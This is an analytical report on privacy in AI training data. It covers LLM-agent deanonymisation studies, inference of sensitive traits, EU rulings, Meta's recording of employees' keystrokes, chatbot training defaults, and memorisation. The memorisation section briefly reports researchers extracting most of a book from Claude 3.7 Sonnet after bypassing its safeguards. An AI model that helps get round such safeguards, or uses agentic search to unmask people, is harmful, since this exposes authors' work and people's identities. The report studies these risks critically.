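None of these browsing studies matched a history to a named person. Doing so requires outside information, such as links the person has posted publicly. *Synthetic Browsing Histories for 50 Countries Worldwide* describes an experiment in which Su and colleagues compared anonymous histories with the links on people's Twitter accounts and identified the correct account for 52% of 60 simulated users.

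Language models have made this last step cheaper. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues used posts, which reveal more about a person than clicks do, and they acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than most. But clickstreams contain search queries and page addresses, which an agent can also read, without the tidy tables of ratings or sites that older attacks needed.

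The same techniques could identify the person behind any detailed record of activity, including pseudonymised medical records and recordings of employees' clicks. A common defence of selling such data for AI training is that the developer has no interest in who the people are. Even if this is true, anyone who obtains the training set can still try to identify them.

### What ordinary clicks reveal

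A company can infer sensitive facts about a person from behavioural data, even if the person never visits a page on those subjects. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of more than 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, which show the pages, products and people they had endorsed. The researchers compressed each person's Likes to 100 numbers and trained a statistical model to predict traits that the volunteers had reported. The model distinguished African American from white users in 95% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly related to being gay, so the model relied mostly on Likes with no obvious connection to sexual orientation.

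The 88% means that if someone picks one gay and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. A model this good might correctly flag 80% of gay men while wrongly flagging 20% of straight men. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, it would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight ones, so most of those flagged would be straight. An advertiser using the model would still reach gay men much more often than by choosing men at random. In a country that persecutes gay people, being wrongly labeled could harm the 190 straight men as much as a correct label could harm the gay men.

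Kosinski and his colleagues needed thousands of people with known traits to train their model. Anyone can now ask an existing language model to infer such traits instead. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used more than 435,000 Facebook adverts that 891 Australian volunteers had seen between 2021 and 2023. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of the adverts and no other information about the volunteers, who need not have clicked on any of them. Gemini could infer something about the volunteers because Facebook chooses adverts partly based on what it has learned about each user.

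Gemini guessed gender correctly for about 76% of the volunteers and party preference for about 42%, compared with 50% and 20% for random guesses based on national statistics. It was no better than chance at guessing income brackets. The party preference result is weaker than it looks because the volunteers' politics seem to have been unusual, which would make the national figures a poor comparison. Always guessing the most popular party nationally would have been right for only 3% of them. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, several models matched or beat human judges at guessing education and employment, and Chen and colleagues estimated that using the models cost less than a two-hundredth of what people would charge.

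Richer data from a phone reveal more. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 465 people installed an app that sent their calendar, contacts, current location and up to ten photographs to language models, then showed them what the models had inferred. The models often drew accurate and intrusive conclusions about the participants and the people around them. After seeing these inferences, participants were less willing to share such data. Radway and colleagues want phones to warn users what an app could infer from their photographs, because current permission requests mention only the photographs.

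### When the EU's court treats indirect clues as sensitive

In August 2022, the CJEU held in case C-184/20 that publishing a name that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as using sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Names are not on Article 9's list of sensitive data, but a reader who sees that a man's partner is called Jonas can deduce his sexual orientation. The court reasoned that a narrower reading of Article 9 would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

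In Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to browsing. The German competition authority had objected to Meta combining people's Facebook accounts with records of their activity on other websites and apps, collected through cookies and embedded features such as the Like button. The court held that if someone visits a site related to one of the sensitive categories, collecting that visit and linking it to the person's account can count as using sensitive data. As in the case on medicine orders, it made no difference whether the information revealed was accurate or whether the company intended to obtain sensitive data. The German courts still had to check whether the data revealed anything sensitive.

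Meta could not rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", because visiting a website does not make the visit public. Even pressing Like or Share is not enough, unless the user has knowingly chosen settings that make that action visible to everyone. Under these rulings, a Jumpshot history that included visits to a cancer charity's website, a political party's membership page and a gay dating site would almost certainly have counted as sensitive data.

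### Whether all behavioural data become sensitive

Critics object that this reasoning has no obvious limit. If musical taste can predict sexual orientation, a list of songs is sensitive, and so is data about nearly everything else people do online. A small shop would need explicit consent to analyse its own sales. People would get so many consent requests that they would stop reading them, and the extra protection for sensitive data would have little effect.

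The rulings do not quite go that far, because in both cases an ordinary person could see the connection between the clue and the sensitive fact. The judges did not rule on traits that only a statistical model can find in thousands of unrelated clicks. In its 2021 guidelines on social media advertising, the EDPB took the view that one visit to a place of worship does not usually make location data sensitive, but that combining it with other data or using it to infer someone's religion may. A regulator could treat clicks similarly, so that a list of songs is ordinary data until a company uses it to predict sexual orientation.

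That line is harder to apply to AI training. A developer who trains a model on clickstreams may not infer anything about anyone, but a later user can ask the model to do so. A long, unfiltered browsing history can also reveal sensitive facts without a sophisticated model. The FTC looked at 100 of Jumpshot's trillions of entries and found a paper on breast cancer symptoms, erotica, and a French dating site URL containing a member's number. The objection mostly describes such histories accurately. They are sensitive, and it is reasonable to ask people before selling their histories.

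Some scholars would change what the law regulates. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. Before drawing a high-risk conclusion about someone, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, the conclusion is relevant to the company's purpose, and the method is reliable. The person could challenge the result afterwards. Daniel Solove argued in 2024 that lawmakers should drop sensitive categories and regulate data according to the harm and risk of each use. His position is close to CIPL's.

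These proposals handle some cases better than a list of categories does. They would let a shop analyse its sales but stop it from guessing, without a good reason, which customers are pregnant. They would also cover harmful uses of data that no list includes, such as signs of a gambling problem. But like CIPL's approach, they depend on outside checks, and histories like Jumpshot's could spread widely before a regulator found a harmful inference. Rules on inferences therefore seem more useful alongside limits on collecting and selling detailed histories than in place of them.

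### Cookie consent and AI browsers

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive is a separate rule that applies before any of these questions. It requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device or reading information already there. The main exception is for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has asked for. Although it is known as the cookie rule, it also covers other ways of reading a device. The consent must meet the GDPR's standard, and the CJEU ruled in 2019, in a case about the lottery organiser Planet49, that a box ticked in advance does not count.

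The cookie rule applies whether or not the information is personal, so a company cannot avoid it by promising to anonymise what it reads. Nor can the company rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. An antivirus company could argue that its software must read web addresses to warn users about dangerous pages, but not that it must read them in order to sell the data. Once a company has the data, the GDPR governs what it does next. Someone who accepts cookies for advertising has not agreed to AI training, which needs its own legal basis. EU lawmakers are considering changes to the cookie rule.

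AI browsers, which have a chatbot built in, can collect more than Avast did, because the chatbot can read the content of a page as well as its address. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it did not train models on the pages people browsed unless they opted in. Even then, it left out pages from sites that blocked its crawler. This let site owners, but not the people described on a page, keep it out of training.

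OpenAI had a different rule for conversations. If users allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations, that permission also covered their conversations in Atlas, including any page content they attached. A patient who left browsing data switched off could therefore still have supplied blood test results for training by asking the chatbot to explain a page of them.

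## Meta's recording of its employees' clicks and keystrokes

From April to June 2026, Meta recorded how its US employees used their work computers so that it could train AI models to do similar work. Unlike Avast's browsing histories, the recordings included keystrokes and screenshots. The employees depended on Meta for their wages, so it is doubtful that they could have consented freely. At first, Meta did not let them refuse. It suspended the programme in June, after an engineer found that anyone in the company could open some of the data.

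### What an agent learns from a recording

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The web has many finished spreadsheets and reports, but few records of people making them step by step. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI laboratory, ran the data company Scale AI in 2024. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes him as saying that year that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere".

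Small error rates matter because office tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 8% of the time.

A recording breaks the work into steps like these. Formats differ between developers, and Meta has not published its own, but one step from an employee's travel claim might contain:

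| Part of the step | Example | What else it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen before the action | An expenses form | A chat window open beside the form |
| Action | A click on the "Currency" menu | Typed text, including passwords |
| Context | The time, the app and the web address | The title of a private document |
| Screen after the action | The open menu | A colleague's message that has just arrived |

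Meta's software took screenshots only occasionally, so many of its steps probably had no picture.

In the simplest training method, imitation learning, the model sees each screen and the steps before it, and predicts what the person did next. The training program measures the error as:

loss = −[log p(a₁ | s₁) + log p(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) + …]

Each s is a screen, each a is an action, and p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual action. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave the person's click a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave that click 1%.

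Training a model on these recordings does not require the person's name, but it does require what was on their screen. Meta said that it was interested in how people use computers, not in the content they were looking at. A model can learn how a dropdown menu opens without knowing what the person was working on, but it needs to know that to learn which option to pick.

### The April announcement

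A Meta researcher announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to colleagues in a memo on 21 April. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the researcher wrote that Meta's models struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

The software covered more than 200 apps and websites. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work could now be training your replacement* lists Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack among them. Gmail was on the approved list, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. When an employee asked how to opt out, he replied that nobody could do so on a company laptop.

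Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content but did not say which data it would exclude. A spokesperson promised that the company would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. Turner reports in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* that in May the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that no humans were reviewing the data and that Meta stripped out content "as much as is possible".

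### What routine work puts on a screen

Suppose an engineer on a work visa is filling in a form for the company's immigration lawyer. She signs in to Gmail, where the password box shows dots, but a keystroke log can contain the actual characters. She opens a scan of her passport, and a screenshot copies it. While she types, a message appears on her screen from a colleague in Dublin, saying that he will miss a meeting because he is having surgery.

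A filter that looks for known formats could catch a passport number she types, but probably not the one in the scan, and not the colleague's sentence, which is health data.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about how much MCI captured. One employee analysed its log files and concluded that it recorded web addresses, code changes and whatever people copied and pasted, and stored this data unencrypted. Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling write that other employees replicated her analysis. A Meta spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the details.

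Meta told employees outside the United States that MCI would record emails and chats they exchanged with American colleagues who had the tool. It also records what other people write when it appears on an employee's screen, such as a spouse's message to a personal Gmail account or a Facebook user's complaint. Like the children in other people's Facebook posts, these people have no setting to change, and their data is collected through someone else's device.

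Meta also told staff that it had "dissociated" the recordings from employees' identities and so could not find or delete one person's data. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse a request to find or delete someone's data on this ground only if it can show that it cannot identify the person. That would be hard to show for an email that includes the sender's name and address.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at noyb, thinks the programme also violates the purpose limitation rule, because European employees wrote their messages to do their jobs, not to train a model. Meta told the Irish regulator that the tool was not mainly meant to collect data about EU employees or to record what was on people's screens. This may help Meta argue that it was not monitoring Europeans, but the messages are still personal data.

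### From protest to suspension

On 12 May, flyers appeared in several US offices calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that the company stop collecting such data for AI training. Its organisers wrote that some executives had been able to opt out, and that employees had asked for the privacy reviews but received no completed ones. Bosworth had told staff the project had passed a privacy review. More than 1,600 people had signed by the end of May, and the total later passed 1,800.

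In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. People who handled sensitive material, or who had trouble with bandwidth or charging, could apply for an exemption. According to heise online's *After protests*, Meta also said that it would summarise what people typed instead of storing their exact words, and that only a few engineers could access the raw data. The engineer with the visa form could now keep her passport out of the recording if she remembered to pause it, but she could not know in advance when her colleague would write about his surgery.

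On 22 June, a Meta engineer warned colleagues that MCI data were open to the whole company. The warning covered 45,000 database tables, which included private conversations, transcriptions and "people and performance data", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. HR Brew, citing Quartz, reports that the exposed material also included one employee's tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale where 0 is the most severe, and paused the programme the same day. It said it had no sign that employees had accessed the data improperly.

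Bosworth first blamed wrongly configured access controls. In an interview released in July, he said that a researcher had put a transformed copy of the data where it did not belong. Both explanations can be true, and the second points to a weakness in Meta's safeguards. Strict limits on who can open the raw recordings do little if researchers can make processed copies that are not covered by those limits. AI training requires processed copies, because someone has to clean, label and rearrange the data before a model can use them.

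The programme was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had not cancelled it but would make participation optional if it resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. If it did, deleting the tables would not remove the recordings' influence on the model.

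No data protection authority appears to have opened a formal investigation, although Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called one "essential" in May. A lawsuit is under way in California, where 26 of the roughly 8,000 employees whom Meta had chosen to lay off sued the company in federal court on 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that Meta used AI systems and keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose whom to dismiss, and that it disproportionately selected people on medical, parental or family leave. According to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, the complaint describes a monitoring programme that Meta only later announced as MCI.

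If the plaintiffs prove that MCI recordings were used to decide the layoffs, Meta broke its promise not to use them to assess performance. But the activity data could have come from another system, since large companies also log activity on work laptops for security. An employee can't tell which system her manager's data came from, so a promise about later use gives her little protection unless an outsider can check that it is kept.

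### Why European regulators doubt consent at work

The MCI software showed employees a prompt asking them to agree to the recording. According to heise online, some repeatedly ignored the prompt, while others found ways to disable the software in their device settings. A prompt that people must accept to keep using a work laptop only notifies them, and it would not count as consent under the GDPR.

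Making the button optional would not fully solve the problem. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and according to its preamble, consent should not be relied on where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent conclude that employees can rarely refuse an employer without fearing the consequences, so consent is the wrong legal basis for most data processing at work. This applies even if the fear is unfounded. Meta announced MCI in the same week that it confirmed it would cut a tenth of its workforce, and an employee could reasonably have wondered whether refusing would affect their chances of keeping their job.

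The EDPB accepts employees' consent in exceptional cases. In its example, a film crew will be filming in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. The consent is valid because those who decline are not penalized and get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day.

A European employer could claim legitimate interest instead, but its case would be weaker than the one Meta made in Cologne, where users could object and the posts were public. MCI began without an opt-out, and it recorded private messages. Valerio De Stefano, a labour law scholar at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that the practice would probably violate the GDPR. He also said that German courts accept keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

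### What US law allows

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about monitoring in general terms. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require such notice. An employer that has given notice can generally make monitoring a condition of using its equipment.

California law gives employees somewhat more protection. The state's consumer privacy statute has covered them since 2023, and the petition cites their rights to know what an employer collects, to have it corrected or deleted, and to limit its use. These rights mostly apply once the employer has the data, and they do not include a general right to refuse collection. The statute also requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. That requirement seems the most promising basis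 for challenging a programme like MCI, because it applies whether or not anyone consented.

### What a paid panel would change

Meta could instead have paid volunteers to perform office tasks on separate computers, using invented names and accounts. Anyone who declined would lose only the fee, not their job. The screens would show no real passwords, passports or messages from colleagues.

Zuckerberg answered that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees are on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. Real work also includes interruptions, mistakes and odd requests that an invented task may leave out. Both are reasonable points about quality, but Zuckerberg's is weaker than it sounds. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, whose Outlier platform has more than 700,000 contributors with master's degrees and doctorates, according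 to RTÉ. Agents can also learn basic skills, such as using a dropdown menu, from people who aren't exceptionally intelligent.

Cost would not have been much of an obstacle either. RTÉ reports rates of up to $120 an hour for clinicians who write questions for AI models and rank the answers. At $100 an hour, 1,000 people working 100 hours each would cost $10 million, less than 0.01% of the maximum of $135 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2026. It is unclear whether 100,000 hours would be enough, but Bosworth said in the July interview that variety matters far more than volume, and that MCI had been collecting too much of the same thing. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that he gave this as the reason for widening the opt-outs. That reason also weakens the case for having recorded nearly everyone.

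Paying people for their data does not protect others whose information it contains. OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors to upload real documents from past and current jobs, after removing confidential material themselves. The contractors agree to this and are paid, but their former employers, colleagues and clients neither agree nor get paid. A panel protects these people only if its members work with invented material. If the volunteers are the company's own staff, having an outside firm recruit them would also help, so that managers never learn who declined.

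### Training a replacement

Many employees objected to the purpose of the recordings as much as to the intrusion. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. The employee who analysed the log files thought so much data could produce a complete model of how an office worker does a job, including which document to open and what to do next. Platformer compares the programme to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of timing factory workers' movements so managers could standardise the work and give it to cheaper workers.

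Meta's recordings capture the habits and judgement that make employees hard to replace, while a manual covers only what its author chooses to write down. Meta offered employees nothing extra in return. It can argue that employers have always owned the work they pay for, and that asking staff to write manuals or train a successor is ordinary. It also says the agents are meant to help people with everyday tasks.

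Privacy law does little to protect employees from being replaced by an agent trained on recordings of their work. If Meta had removed every name, password and private message, the recordings would have raised few data protection questions, and the agent would have been just as able to take over the work. Individual consent would not help much either. An employee who refuses protects her privacy, but an agent trained on the nine in ten who agree can still replace her.

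Workers can deal with that risk only as a group, by bargaining over pay, retraining or job guarantees before the recording starts. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the workplace's elected works council, if there is one, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. The council can't veto the automation itself, but its power to veto the monitoring helps employees bargain. Meta's employees in the US had a petition, and those in the UK began a union drive in May.

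## Chatbot conversations used for training by default

The developers of most large consumer chatbots train AI models on users' conversations unless the user turns a setting off. These conversations can reveal more than a record of someone's clicks, because people describe their symptoms, debts and quarrels in full sentences and attach documents. Unlike web scrapers, chatbot developers have accounts for most of their users and could ask them for permission on screen, but most assume permission unless a user opts out.

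### The current settings

This section describes the settings for personal accounts, based mainly on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and the help pages of Microsoft and xAI (2025).

| Chatbot | Training on at the start? | How to refuse | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats |
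| Claude (Anthropic) | The user must choose; in 2025 the switch started on | Turn off the model improvement setting | Up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training; deleted chats disappear within 30 days |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, for adults | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers read; 72 hours with the setting off |
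| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, in most countries | Turn off training in the privacy settings | 18 months |
| Grok (xAI) | xAI may train on chats but does not state how the switch starts | Turn off "Improve the model" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |

Opting out of training is harder with Meta AI. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) confirms that the company may train on messages people share with its AI features. Europeans can object, but an AI ethics lecturer told PolitiFact that Americans have no standard legal right to do so.

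Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared five chatbots and found that subscribers to personal plans had the same training settings as free users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not train on business customers' data by default, and Microsoft excludes people who sign in to Copilot with a work account. Employees therefore have more protection when they use a company account for work than when they use a personal account for something as private as a divorce.

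AI companies may still use some conversations after a user opts out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates one answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google may use the last 24 hours of a Gemini user's chats when that user sends feedback. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may train its safety models on conversations it flags for safety review. Anthropic also says that opting out does not affect models it has already trained or training runs in progress.

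### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. On 28 August 2025, it announced a new policy for its Free, Pro and Max plans in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. The policy also covered use of the programming tool Claude Code on those plans, but not business, government or education customers.

MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that existing users saw a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a small switch that was already on, and a faint "Not now". Someone who pressed "Accept" without turning off the switch agreed to both the new terms and training with one click. New users got the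 same default when they signed up, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Existing users could put off the decision until 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could continue.

People who allowed training also accepted a retention period of five years instead of 30 days. The new terms covered new chats and any old ones the user resumed, so asking a follow-up question could add an earlier conversation to the training data.

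Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. It notified them, and they eventually had to answer to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls the change a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic required an answer but preselected one. In September 2026, Vonk found that Anthropic's pricing page listed training as "none by default", but that Anthropic had not published the default setting of the switch on the sign-up screen.

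The Decoder argues that the design breaks European law, under which a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. That objection applies only if the developer relies on consent. Google, for example, relies on legitimate interest to train on Gemini chats in Europe. But a commercial developer would probably still need explicit consent under Article 9 for chats that contain sensitive data, such as a diagnosis.

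### What six developers disclose

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, including help pages linked from the policies or the chatbots. They labelled each passage by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy statute, and a second team member checked the labels.

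The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default after Anthropic changed its policy. The evidence was weaker for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova. All six companies seemed to keep at least some chats indefinitely, often for safety investigations. Only Microsoft stated that it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

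Users would have trouble finding all this out. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, and most companies left important details out of their main privacy policy. Some companies also had people read chats. Meta contractors told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

King and colleagues also concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, though Google did so only if teenagers opted in. This finding is less certain because, for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred it from the companies' silence and from the fact that they accepted users aged 13 and over. The paper's summary table, however, lists Amazon as not accepting teenagers. Privacy policies are also incomplete evidence, since a developer may filter chats more or less carefully than it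 has promised.

### What an unchanged setting shows about consent

In an experiment published in 2002, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse showed people an unticked box at the end of an online health survey. One group had to tick the box to agree to hear about more surveys, and 48% did. The other group had to tick it to refuse, and 96% left it unticked and were counted as agreeing. Because the researchers had assigned people at random, the two groups should have had similar wishes. About half of the people who "agreed" in the second group therefore did so only because of how the box was set up, and they could not be identified from the records.

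Defaults often influence what people choose, though the size of the effect varies. A 2019 analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, an opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would agree under opt-in, an effect of that size means about 75% would agree under opt-out. In a few studies, the opt-out default lowered uptake.

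Opt-in can also misrepresent what people want. Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online in 2003 whether they would donate their organs, and 42% agreed under opt-in, compared with 82% under opt-out. When people had to choose with neither answer preselected, 79% agreed, so many who stayed silent under opt-in would probably have been willing. But after experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping site, Christine Utz and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fewer than 0.1% would accept third-party cookies if the site left every box unticked.

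It is hard to say which of these cases AI training resembles more. Someone who leaves training on may support it, not care, or not know about it. Vonk works with chatbots every day and did not know the switch existed until he began researching his comparison. The wording of the setting can also affect the choice. King and colleagues think OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. A developer could find out what its users want by showing them a screen with neither answer selected, and could then publish the results. Until then, an unchanged setting shows that the user had a chance to object, which may help a company that relies on legitimate interest, but it is poor evidence of consent.

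### How a model can reproduce a conversation

A language model learns to predict the next token, a short fragment of text. Training usually teaches it general patterns, but it can also make one particular continuation so likely that the model repeats a passage word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. To test for it, they give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. The chance that it reproduces the next 50 tokens is:

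p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct token, given everything before it. To have an even chance of reproducing the whole passage, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. But an attacker can try many times, and the chance of getting the passage at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per attempt. A passage with a one in a thousand chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts.

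A model can't memorise most of its training text. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, but developers train models of that size on tens of terabytes of text.

The risk that a model will reproduce its training data is concentrated in certain passages, especially repeated ones. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Larger models memorise more, and a longer prompt from the original text makes it easier to extract what follows.

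Recent tests on books show how much a large model can store. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting the same book from commercial chatbots. They recovered about 96% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any. GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before it refused to continue. The developers have since replaced all three models.

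These results overstate the risk to an ordinary chat, because the web contains many copies of Harry Potter, while a private conversation usually appears in the training data once. But a person who pastes the same CV into 30 chats creates 30 copies. Models can also reproduce text found in only one training document. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that the early model GPT-2 could do this with names, phone numbers and email addresses, though some of the documents repeated the text many times.

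One user's decision to opt out may also affect other people's privacy. Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they removed some people's email addresses from the training data and retrained their models, the new models reproduced other people's addresses that the earlier ones had not. The experiments used small models and emails, and outside researchers can't easily repeat them on chat logs, which developers seldom release.

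### The developers' case

Real conversations contain things that are hard to invent, such as the colloquial phrases and local references Microsoft mentions in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*. OpenAI argues in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that exposure to real-world problems makes its models more accurate and safer. A conversation can also show where an answer failed. If a user asks how to cancel a lease, rejects the reply because it cites the law of the wrong country, and then accepts a corrected one, the developer can train the model to prefer the corrected answer. Anthropic says real chats also help it detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless conversations.

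This is plausible, but none of these statements includes a measurement of how much the chats improve the models, or how much worse the models would be with only volunteers' chats. The companies already train their models without most business conversations. A developer could reply that people ask about different things at home, and that volunteers may not be typical users. Those are reasons to collect some consumer chats, but they don't show that training needs to be on by default.

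Developers also argue that filtering makes the risk small. Microsoft removes identifying details, blurs faces in images, and does not train on uploaded files, although it may train on what the user and Copilot say about those files. Anthropic removes identifying details from the chats it keeps for training and teaches Claude not to repeat personal data. Removing a name and phone number reduces the harm if a passage leaks, but a message about a headteacher's affair in a small village may still identify the headteacher. Teaching a model to refuse does not delete what it has memorised, as the extraction of books from Claude showed.

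A stronger protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can influence the model and adds random noise to each training step. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. When Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens from training documents, they found no sign that it had memorised the next 50. However, the protection reduced the model's performance to roughly that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee also covers each passage of 1,024 tokens separately, so it is weaker for a fact that a person mentions in many chats.

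### Children and parental consent

US law protects children under 13 more strictly. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a company that runs a service aimed at children, or knows a user is under 13, needs verifiable parental consent before it collects the child's personal data. The FTC updated its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company must now get separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said disclosing data to train AI is not integral, so a parent can let a child use a talking toy without letting its maker send the recordings to an AI developer.

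The requirement for separate consent applies when a company discloses children's data to others. A company that trains its own model on children's chats still needs parental consent to collect them, but it can request consent for collection and training together if it tells parents about the training. The rule also prohibits companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

That prohibition addresses a problem the FTC had already encountered with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and of keeping transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon had argued that the recordings helped Alexa understand speech. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were especially useful for training. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and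 to stop improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete. Three FTC commissioners wrote that machine learning did not excuse breaking the law.

COPPA does not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17, so their protection depends largely on company policy and state law. Anthropic does not accept users under 18, and Microsoft does not train on chats from users who are signed in as minors. OpenAI lets parents control training on a teenager's chats if their accounts are linked. xAI requires a parent's permission for users under 18 and leaves parents to choose the data settings. These rules work only if the company knows the user's age.

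### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Some characters acted as friends, romantic partners or therapists. One therapist character promised consumer groups testing the service that "[a]nything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

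Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, DC. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

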